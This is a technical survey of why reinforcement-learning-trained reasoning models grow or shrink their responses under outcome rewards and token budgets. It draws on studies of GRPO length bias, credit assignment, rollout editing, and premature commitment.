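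A tight token limit encourages short rollouts only if finishing earns some reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared rewards under a limit of 8,192 tokens. When rewards gave partial credit for answers that overlapped the correct one, the share of rollouts hitting the limit fell to about 1%. When only exact matches were rewarded, it ended at 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% in three runs. Under that reward, a finished wrong answer earns zero, just like an unfinished one, so a model that is usually wrong gains little by finishing. The paper presents the limit's effect as a hypothesis and has no control experiment to separate it from the model's existing tendency to use its tools concisely.

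### Indifference is not a preference for length

Qu and colleagues wrote that training with a large budget "would encourage redundancy", but their premises explain only why redundant reasoning would persist, not why it would grow. If short and long correct rollouts earn the same reward, a model that already repeats itself has no incentive to stop, but a concise model has no incentive to become wordy either.

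Longer responses need a cause beyond the reward for correctness, such as the way GRPO averages over the tokens in a response or the credit it gives to text written after the answer. Length can also fall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO reduced the average response to almost zero tokens, as the model learned to answer without writing out its reasoning. When the researchers added a reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty, responses grew without limit. This is one study of one kind of task, but it shows that an outcome reward doesn't always make responses longer.

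### Small gains at any token cost

An outcome reward sometimes favours longer solutions. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems, and a 5,000-token check at the end of each trace would raise this to 91%. The check would raise the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.91, so the reward favours including it. The same would be true if the check took 10,000 tokens, or any other number that fits the budget, because the reward doesn't depend on how many tokens the model uses.

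Suppose a model can add a 5,000-token check to each solution, which raises its chance of a right answer by one percentage point. Over 100 problems, it would write 500,000 extra tokens for an average of one more right answer. Someone paying for those tokens might prefer the lower accuracy, but a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one favours the check, however long it is. If the reward also subtracted 0.000003 for each token, the check would reduce the average reward by 0.015 through added length and raise it by only 0.01 through accuracy, so the model would get a higher reward without it.

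The check would lower accuracy if it pushed more than about 1.1% of the otherwise successful rollouts over the token limit, because the lost answers would outnumber the corrected ones. A one-point gain is also hard to detect in a group of eight rollouts, so training might take a long time to reinforce the habit. But the same habit can appear on thousands of problems, and the reward does not discourage it when the token budget is generous. Small gains of this kind explain growth in length better than the absence of a length penalty does.

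Long reasoning may also have benefits that don't show up on the training problems. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found that more reasoning during training can keep improving accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems after accuracy on familiar ones has leveled off. One of its two tests used looped Transformers, which reason by passing data through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing tokens. A developer who limited reasoning during training to the amount that helps on familiar problems could therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

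### Failing to finish under a smaller budget

Redundant reasoning wastes tokens and can also prevent a model from answering. Qu and colleagues identify this as the second harm of a large training budget, since the model may not finish under a smaller one. For example, a model might find the right answer after 3,000 tokens and keep checking it until it reaches 9,000. Under a training budget of 16,000 tokens, it earns full reward. Under a deployment budget of 6,000, it runs out of tokens before it replies, even though it found the answer halfway through.

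Forcing an answer can help distinguish this failure from a real shortage of reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested the original Qwen3.5-4B in two conditions with the same total token limit. In one, the model had to finish by itself. In the other, they forced an answer from any unfinished trace, allowing 16 tokens for the answer on GPQA-Diamond and 120 on AIME. The figures are accuracy in percent.

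| Total tokens allowed, approximately | GPQA-Diamond, unaided | GPQA-Diamond, forced | AIME, unaided | AIME, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 4.0 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 8,300 | 31.3 | 66.8 | 5.6 | 21.7 |
| 16,500 | 69.5 | 75.8 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 32,900 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 65.0 | 69.4 |

At the smallest limit on GPQA-Diamond, the model could often pick the right option but almost never finished in time to give it. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so luck accounts for some, but not most, of the 60.3% accuracy. On AIME, by contrast, forcing an answer at the smallest limit raised accuracy only to 9.4%, which suggests that 4,200 tokens were too few for this model on most of those problems.

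A model can also fail to finish problems that it could have answered with hardly any reasoning. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with 512 tokens for everything it wrote. With its reasoning trace turned off, the model scored 93.1% and used 152 tokens on average. With the trace turned on, it scored 56.9%. Only 37.4% of the responses with a trace finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The researchers tried to extract a number from each of the others, and 31.8% of these were right. The overall accuracy is the weighted average:

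$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% \approx 56.9\%$$

Easy problems probably take fewer tokens, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that the unfinished responses would have been as accurate. But 512 tokens were clearly enough for most of these problems. The larger Qwen3.5-27B did worse, scoring 18.4% with a reasoning trace and 95.5% without one, because only 0.7% of its responses with a trace finished. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 17% with truncated reasoning at half its token budget and 53% with no reasoning.

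Shorter traces make this failure less likely. The six models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens without a limit. How much of their performance they kept under tighter limits depended more on how many tokens they normally used than on their normal accuracy.

None of these comparisons varied the training budget, so they don't show that a large budget caused the long traces. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer well when its reasoning was cut off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens, and compared it with a model trained by GRPO under a single limit of 8,000. Their model was more accurate at every budget, and the version that weighted all four limits equally did best at small ones.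 However, a version rewarded only at 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every budget, so part of the gain must have come from their other changes, including training the final answer separately from the reasoning.

### Measuring the budget against the problem

The argument needs a budget "well below" which solutions usually fall, but Qu and colleagues don't say how far below. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define a quantity that could make this precise. The relative budget of a problem is

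$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

where $H$ is the training budget and $T$ is the number of tokens the model writes before its first correct solution. In the example with eight rollouts, suppose that each one stops as soon as it has the answer. The average is then 3,500 tokens, so the relative budget is about 4.6 with 16,000 tokens and about 1.1 with 4,000. If some of the rollouts included checks after the answer, $T$ would be shorter than the rollout and the relative budget larger.

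Their main result describes how learning depends on $\xi$. In the table, $f(\xi)$ is the chance of solving a problem in a small fraction of the usual time. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors, and are for a fixed limit on how much one round of training can change the model.

| Relative budget | Possible improvement per round | Rollouts needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|
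| Far below 1 | $H\sqrt{f(\xi)}$ | $f(\xi)^{-3/2}$ |
| Around 1 | $H$ | constant |
| Far above 1 | $H/\xi$ | $\xi$ |

When the budget is too small, successes are so rare that the number of rollouts needed grows without limit. A very large budget slows learning but doesn't stop it. At a fixed $H$, raising the relative budget from 4 to 8 halves the possible improvement and doubles the rollouts needed. The training step usually has to shrink as well, which makes the number of rollouts grow with $\xi^2$.

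The result covers only problems the model can solve in a finite average time. It also assumes that the spread of solution times is proportional to their average, and that early solutions don't become rare too quickly.

The experiments roughly match the theory. Wachi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO under different token budgets. Accuracy after training rose sharply as the relative budget approached 1 and leveled off beyond about 1.5. They put the best range at 1.5 to 2.0, which is 5,250 to 7,000 tokens in the example.

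However, the theory doesn't use the plain outcome reward. A rollout that first reaches a correct solution at token $T$ receives $H - T + 1$, so under a budget of 16,000 tokens a 1,000-token solution receives 15,001 and a 6,000-token solution receives 10,001. An outcome reward would give each of them 1. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reward for success wouldn't distinguish early solutions from late ones, and leave the extension to 0/1 rewards as an open problem. The difference matters most for large budgets. When every rollout in a group succeeds, their reward still separates fast solutions from slow ones, while GRPO with an outcome reward gets no learning signal from the group. The relative budget is a useful measure of how generous a budget is, but we can't use the theorem to confirm an argument about a reward that ignores length.

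### Several problems in one budget

Another way to make length matter is to have several problems share one token limit. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three problems in one prompt and had the model solve them in order within a total of 5,120 tokens. The main part of the reward is the fraction of the three answers that are correct, and a smaller part is for following the answer format. The reward has no length term, but a model that writes too much on one problem may have no tokens left for the next.

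The follow-up from October 2026, by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, states this as a proposition. Suppose a concise rollout completes $K_c$ of $N$ problems and a verbose one completes only $K_v$. If $p_i$ is the chance of getting problem $i$ right, the concise rollout's expected accuracy reward is higher by

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(p_{K_v+1} + \cdots + p_{K_c}\right)$$

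If the model has a 90% chance of solving each of three problems and a verbose rollout finishes only two, the difference is 0.9/3 = 0.3. The proposition assumes that shortening the work doesn't reduce accuracy on the problems both rollouts complete. It also assumes that the model works through the problems in order and gets no credit for an unfinished one.

The shared budget also changes the value of the 5,000-token check. Raising one problem's chance of success from 90% to 91% adds 0.01/3 to the expected reward. If the check uses up the tokens needed for another problem with a 90% chance, it also removes 0.9/3, for a net loss of about 0.297. If the budget has room for the check and all three problems, the check still raises the expected reward.

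Putting several problems in one rollout also lets the model learn something when no rollout finishes. If four rollouts reach the token limit after getting zero, one, two and one answers right, their rewards still differ, so training can reinforce the best one. If each rollout had only one problem and none finished, all four would earn zero.

Yang and colleagues then tested the trained models on one problem at a time. The table gives results before and after training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from the April paper, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from the October paper, which used a shared budget of 8,000 tokens.

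| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy (%) | 4B: accuracy (%) | 8B: accuracy (%) | 1.5B: tokens | 4B: tokens | 8B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 70.0 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 60.0 | 8,482 → 3,173 | 20,773 → 17,498 | 17,832 → 13,693 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 → 87.5 | 97.5 → 100.0 | 95.0 → 97.5 | 5,713 → 2,637 | 10,457 → 7,128 | 6,988 → 4,516 |
| Minerva | 43.4 → 48.5 | 66.2 → 68.4 | 61.0 → 62.9 | 5,413 → 2,494 | 4,576 → 3,338 | 4,910 → 3,674 |
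| MATH-500 | 91.4 → 87.6 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 95.4 → 94.4 | 3,099 → 1,868 | 5,136 → 3,713 | 4,010 → 2,773 |
| Olympiad | 62.1 → 62.9 | 83.3 → 85.2 | 75.0 → 77.3 | 7,017 → 2,969 | 13,069 → 10,717 | 10,767 → 7,654 |

Every model used fewer tokens on every benchmark, and accuracy rose more often than it fell. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the accuracy changes there are less impressive than they look. The 4B model got four more right, and the other two models each got two fewer. The 1.5B model had a more substantial loss on MATH-500, where it got 19 fewer of the 500 problems right. It also shortened its responses the most.

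The October paper also reports results for the 4B model, but they are not an independent replication. The model's accuracy and token counts on AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and the Olympiad problems are identical to those published in April, which suggests that both papers report results for the same trained model.

It is also unclear how much of the shortening came from competition between problems. Three problems sharing 5,120 tokens have about 1,700 each, while the 1.5B model originally averaged at least 3,099 on every benchmark. A limit that tight could shorten responses by itself, as it did for Zavidnyi and colleagues with one problem per rollout. To isolate the effect of sharing, Yang and colleagues would need to train the same model on single problems with a third of the budget. Their model's accuracy nevertheless held up much better than in the main experiment of Zavidnyi and colleagues, where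 Qwen3.5-4B, given 64,000 tokens on AIME, lost an average of 30.2 points after training with the smaller budget and 24.6 after training with the larger.

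## What makes answers grow longer during training

An outcome reward is the same for a correct answer whether the response is short or long, yet responses often grow longer during training. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it demonstrations, wrote longer responses as training went on. Researchers have traced this kind of growth to the way training spreads credit over a response, to a division by length in the training formula, and to the difficulty of the training problems. These causes lengthen different responses or different parts of a response, so it matters whether the extra tokens come after a correct answer, in wrong answers or on easy questions.

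### One advantage for the whole response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a positive advantage reinforces any rechecking of the answer along with the reasoning that found it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this uniform credit is the main reason responses grow. An algorithm that estimated the chance of success at each point would give the rechecking little credit, because the chance was already high before the rechecking began.

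Uniform credit also works in the other direction, however. Models recheck wrong answers too, and a negative advantage makes that rechecking less probable. Take eight rollouts on one problem, four right and four wrong, with advantages of +1 and −1. In this invented example, the net credit for rechecking is the number of right rollouts that do it minus the number of wrong ones:

| Right rollouts that recheck | Wrong rollouts that recheck | Net credit |
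|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +1 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −1 |

Rechecking becomes more common only in the first case.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, state this condition explicitly. To a first approximation, they write one rollout's contribution to the update as

$$\frac{A}{n}\left(\sum_{s \le m} \psi_s + \sum_{s > m} \psi_s\right)$$

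where $A$ is the advantage, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, $m$ is the sentence at which the correct answer first appears, and $\psi_s$ is the change to the model that would make sentence $s$ more probable. The same $A$ multiplies the sentences before and after the answer. Text after the answer therefore gains from training only if it tends to occur in rollouts with a positive advantage.

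Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. They had a program read each trace sentence by sentence until it could extract a correct answer, then counted the words associated with checking and verifying before and after that point.

As accuracy on AIME 2024 improved, the number of checking words rose both before and after the answer. The increase before the answer may well reflect useful checking, while the increase after it looks like overthinking. Because these are counts, part of the rise could come from longer traces.

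One of their examples shows both kinds of growth on a problem that asks how many minutes a walk takes. Early in training, the model worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but answered 344. Later it added a conversion step and got the correct answer, 204. Later still, it gave 204, wrote a block of verification, and gave 204 again.

A wrong rollout may never contain the correct answer, so the researchers compared right and wrong rollouts by counting how often each repeated its own final answer after first stating it. On the same problems, right rollouts did this more often than wrong ones, although the difference was slight when training began. The condition therefore held in this run, and training could amplify the difference.

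It is less clear why correct rollouts repeat themselves more. Perhaps the repetitions are checks that helped them succeed, in which case it was right to reinforce checking. Or perhaps a model that finds a clean solution settles on it early and has plenty of room left to repeat it, while a model that is lost keeps changing its answer. In that case, training rewards repetition that did not contribute to the success. Counting repetitions doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

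### Editing out the text after the answer

To fix this, Wei and colleagues give the text after the answer separate credit. For each problem, they sample four rollouts and try to make a shortened copy of each. Starting from the sentence where the correct answer first appears, they append "Final Answer" and let the model finish. They cut the trace at the first sentence where the model then gives the same correct answer and closes its reasoning. The model writes a new reply, and they keep the edit only if that reply is also right. Otherwise, they use an unedited copy.

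A successful edit scores 1, an unedited right rollout 0 and a wrong one −1. If all four originals are right and all four edits succeed, the mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the edits get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. This would punish the originals for the opening they share with the edits, including the reasoning that found the answer. The researchers therefore exclude the shared opening from the original's update, so the negative advantage applies only to the text after the cut. They also relax the usual limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, because the model would rarely have written the edited endings by itself.

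They tested the method on three Qwen3 models that could already reason. The table shows average reasoning tokens and accuracy across GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and three years of AIME.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 / 71.8% | 16,739 / 71.5% | 17,051 / 70.5% | 12,545 / 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 / 63.6% | 13,365 / 63.2% | 13,030 / 62.6% | 10,572 / 63.9% |
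| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 / 80.8% | 13,238 / 78.7% | 13,710 / 79.1% | 10,979 / 79.8% |

Editing shortened reasoning by 22% to 28%, and accuracy changed by a percentage point or less. On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, most of the reduction came after the first correct answer. The reduction was smaller on programming problems, perhaps because all the training problems were in math.

These results support the remedy more strongly than the diagnosis. Ordinary GRPO shortened all three models' traces by 2% to 9%. The growth appeared in a base model, while the editing experiments used models whose traces were no longer growing. The scoring also ranks the shorter of two correct rollouts higher, so it would remove text after the answer regardless of what caused it. The token counts are not quite a fair comparison, because the researchers stopped the editing run once its traces were short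 enough, while the other methods were meant to run for 100 steps.

More direct evidence about credit comes from an ablation in which the researchers also applied the original's negative advantage to the shared opening. Reasoning before the answer shrank more than in any other variant, and accuracy later fell. Training had discouraged useful reasoning because of the text that followed it. Giving every token the same credit can presumably also encourage useless text when it follows useful reasoning.

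### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages over the tokens in a response instead of adding them up. Leaving out clipping, the limit on how far an update can change a token's probability, response $i$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where $|o_i|$ is its number of tokens, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it. At the start of an update, every $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1, so each token has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this creates a length bias.

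| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a fixed divisor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −1 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Right | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.0001 |
| Right | 10,000 | +1 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |

Dividing by length gives each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the penalty that each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets. At the start of an update, this has the same effect as training without the division on a reward of $A_i/|o_i|$. A wrong answer would then score −0.001 at 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 at 10,000, while a right answer would score +0.001 and +0.0001, so training favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

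The division therefore lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, so it cannot by itself explain redundant reasoning in correct answers. It could contribute indirectly, because a model has no reliable signal while reasoning of whether its answer will be right, and the longer reasoning it learns from wrong answers may carry over to correct ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the token limit for responses during training, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

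They compared the two algorithms by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the MATH dataset with an outcome reward. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also wrote much longer responses under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO. Since Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but wrong answers were shorter, as the argument implies they should be.

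The same division also appears in code for PPO, the older algorithm that uses a critic. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same fixed length and the division does no harm.

### The same bias in PPO

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues derive a similar result for PPO. The critic predicts the reward after each token, and PPO computes each token's advantage from how these predictions change. Let $R$ be the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. The last token gets the full $R$, the one before it gets $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2 R$, and so on, where $\lambda$ is a setting that is usually 0.95. Over a long response, these contributions add up to

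$$R\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots) \approx \frac{R}{1-\lambda} = 20R$$

whatever its length. Averaging over $T$ tokens then gives a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, of about

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error from fluctuations in the critic's other predictions. For a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For a right answer with $R = 1$, it is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. Lower is better, so wrong answers get longer and right ones shorter. The $T$ comes entirely from the averaging, which is the step that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in the code but not in PPO's formula.

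Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes length from the main term but makes the error grow in proportion to length. Fatemi and colleagues advise against this setting because it makes training slow or unstable.

They tested the prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. As training went on, responses grew longer and the loss fell. The model couldn't have been learning which kinds of reasoning succeed, because none of its attempts did.

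Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless reject the explanation that Liu, Chen and colleagues give for GRPO. They object that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, and the weights of a wrong answer's tokens do add up to −1 at any length. But to follow the reward without a length bias, training has to leave out the division, which would make the total for the 10,000-token answer ten times that for the 1,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues' own proof that GRPO reinforces short right answers more strongly also depends on the division.

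Their other explanation concerns the special token that ends a response. If a response is wrong, its negative advantage makes the model less likely to stop where it did, and if it is right, its positive advantage makes stopping there more likely. This leads to the same prediction as the length division, but would still apply under Dr. GRPO.

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence on this. The researchers computed advantages as usual but then trained R1-distilled models on only the correct rollouts or only the incorrect ones. They report accuracy, not length, but they also tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which should hurt longer responses more. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost under that limit.

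| Training | AIME 2024, wrong rollouts only | AIME 2024, right rollouts only | AMC 2023, wrong rollouts only | AMC 2023, right rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| GRPO without the length bias | 4.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The model trained on wrong rollouts lost more accuracy under the limit, which suggests that its responses were longer. Removing the length bias narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so something else about learning from failures seems to lengthen responses, possibly its effect on the end token. The differences are small, though, and accuracy under a limit is a crude substitute for a token count.

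### When the bias shortens responses

A related bias can make responses shrink. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with a variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), keeping everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and became steadily shorter under GSPO.

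The difference comes from clipping. GRPO clips each token separately, so a token that reaches the limit drops out of the update while the rest of the response remains. GSPO compares the probability of the whole response, adjusted for its length, and can drop all of its tokens at once. The researchers set a slightly tighter limit on decreases in probability than on increases, and found that GSPO dropped more wrong responses than right ones. The remaining updates came mainly from right responses, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. They argue that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias towards short answers matters less.

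The paper's correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by the response's length to cancel the division. The table compares response length on a validation set and accuracy on AIME 2024 for two text models.

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

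Removing a length bias therefore made wrong answers shorter in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment and responses longer in this one. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved in both. A developer can't tell from the division alone whether a model's responses will grow or shrink, because that also depends on clipping and on how often the model succeeds.

### Hard problems and easy questions

The choice of training problems also affects length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of harder mathematics problems, to the vision-language model's training data, responses grew under GSPO instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning the problems require. If the model mostly solves a hard problem in rollouts where it tries a second approach, longer responses will succeed more often, and training will reinforce trying again and make responses longer.

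Training on hard problems can also make responses shorter. Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. On all three sets, and under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. They conclude that responses grow longer when the model never solves the training problems and shorter when it solves them occasionally.

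They turned this into a second stage of training, using PPO on only eight problems from the MATH dataset. The smaller model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 3,718 tokens to 2,041 and accuracy from 92.9% to 90.3%. The reward had no length term, but it gave −1 to a response with no boxed answer and only −0.5 to one with a wrong boxed answer, so it also favored finishing in time.

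Problems that a model never solves affect GRPO differently, because every advantage in the group is zero. Fatemi and colleagues tried GRPO on four such problems, and responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They blame the KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting from its original version, which was the only term still affecting training. Many recent training recipes leave out this penalty.

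In January 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Anti-Length Shift* that responses grew longer even on questions for which every rollout was already right when training began. Under GRPO, such questions have zero advantage, so they shouldn't push the model toward longer or shorter responses. The researchers call this growth length shift and found it on both training and test questions.

Wu and colleagues explain length shift as spillover from hard problems. They counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. These words became more frequent on hard test problems, where they may help, and also on problems that the model always solved. Because the same model answers both kinds of problem, training that reinforces these words on hard problems can also make them more common on easy ones, where each can lead to another paragraph of checking.

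Length shift also occurred when the researchers trained the same base model on demonstrations, without any rewards, so it can occur without a reward that ignores length. However, an outcome reward fails to correct the habit of giving longer answers to easy questions.

Wu and colleagues' remedy lets easy questions influence training. When all 32 rollouts on a question are right, they cut off any that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and score it again. A truncated rollout usually loses its answer and gets zero. If one rollout in 32 fails, GRPO's formula gives it an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others about +0.18. That large penalty may be why the method had a noticeable effect even though it changed fewer than 0.5% of responses.

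On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model averaged 15,498 tokens before training, 6,879 after training without this truncation, and 5,151 with it. Accuracy was 30.0%, 51.5% and 52.2%, respectively. Most of the shortening therefore came from the rest of the recipe, which had a training budget of about 8,000 tokens. Truncating outliers shortened responses by a further 25% without lowering accuracy.

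In another of their comparisons, they averaged over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each response, so that long responses counted for more. The average response length on AIME rose from 5,151 tokens to 6,334, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. This change removes much the same length bias as Dr. GRPO does, so the result complicates the case against dividing by length.

### Does longer reasoning mean better reasoning?

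DeepSeek's researchers saw the growth in R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason. As Samineni and colleagues describe this view, the model used more tokens because it had learned to reflect on its work, verify it and backtrack from mistakes. They reject it, while Liu, Chen and colleagues argue more cautiously that a length bias may also have contributed. The competing explanations make different predictions:

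| Explanation | Where the extra tokens should appear | Effect of the extra tokens on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned search and self-correction | Mainly before the first correct answer, on hard problems | Higher |
| Credit for text after the answer | After the first correct answer, in right rollouts | Little or none |
| Division by length | In wrong answers | Little or none |
| Spillover from hard problems | In answers to questions the model already solves | Little or none |

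R1-Zero itself doesn't fit the length-division explanation well. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, on 500 MATH questions. The average right answer grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the division should have shortened the right ones. R1-Zero also solved most of the questions the base model had got wrong. Some of these were presumably harder and needed longer answers, which would explain part of the increase in the average length of right answers.

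In the Dr. GRPO experiment, responses still grew along with the reward after the researchers removed the bias, so learned reasoning could also explain some of the growth. The clearest sign that some growth was a side effect of the bias came later in GRPO training, when responses kept getting longer although the reward was hardly improving. LUSPO's longer responses were also more accurate, but a better training formula could have improved accuracy for reasons other than length.

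The evidence on self-correction is mixed. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so training made reflection more frequent but didn't create it. Liu, Chen and colleagues looked at questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected and sometimes didn't, sampling 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. More reflection is therefore not reliable evidence of better reasoning, although it could still be useful, since a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly.

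The best evidence that longer answers are a side effect of training is that answers grew even when the model's accuracy didn't improve. In Fatemi and colleagues' PPO experiment, responses grew longer on four problems that the model never solved, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment, they grew longer on questions that the model always solved. Learned search could explain the second result only if the model had also started searching on questions where it didn't need to.

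Long reasoning often does help on hard problems, however, as the accuracy lost under Zavidnyi and colleagues' tight training budgets suggests. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that the position of the extra tokens matters more than their number. Accuracy held up when editing removed mainly the text after the first correct answer, but fell when training also discouraged the reasoning that led to that answer.

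## Premature commitment: answering before the problem is solved

Removing text after a right answer saves tokens and does little harm, but pressure to be brief can also remove reasoning needed to reach the right answer. Qu and colleagues warn about premature commitment, in which a model settles on an answer although further reasoning within its token budget would have substantially raised its chance of being right. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) give a small example in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. A model computing 2 + 3 × (4 − 2) adds first and gets 10. When they append "Wait" to keep it going, it corrects the answer to 8.

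*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares, at each point in a trace, the chance of a right answer if the model stops there with the chance if it keeps reasoning. Stopping helps when the first is higher, for example when the model is about to abandon a right answer. Stopping is premature when the second is much higher. Researchers can't read the second probability from a finished trace, so they have to estimate it by making the model continue. A short trace with a wrong answer therefore doesn't establish premature commitment.

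### Failures that look similar

A model that hits its token limit before answering hasn't committed to anything, and treating the interruption as the model's choice can reverse a study's conclusion. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a reasoning trace keeps a model from settling on a wrong answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the trace seemed to help, because the model gave wrong answers less often. However, 35 responses contained no answer, and in 31 of them the limit had cut the reasoning short. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every response finished and the apparent benefit disappeared.

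A forced answer is different again, because the operator ended the reasoning. The model might never have settled on that answer by itself.

Researchers also use "underthinking" for models that switch approaches too often, even when they take a long time to answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science questions. On average, the models used 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones, and they switched approaches far more often. In one wrong response, QwQ began with an approach that could have led to the right answer but abandoned it too soon, after 411 tokens. It then tried other approaches and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

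More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that Wang and colleagues counted as correct. They judged the approaches using two R1-distilled models that were given the right answer. The 70% figure is uncertain because these models were wrong on about 18% of the 90 examples used to test them.

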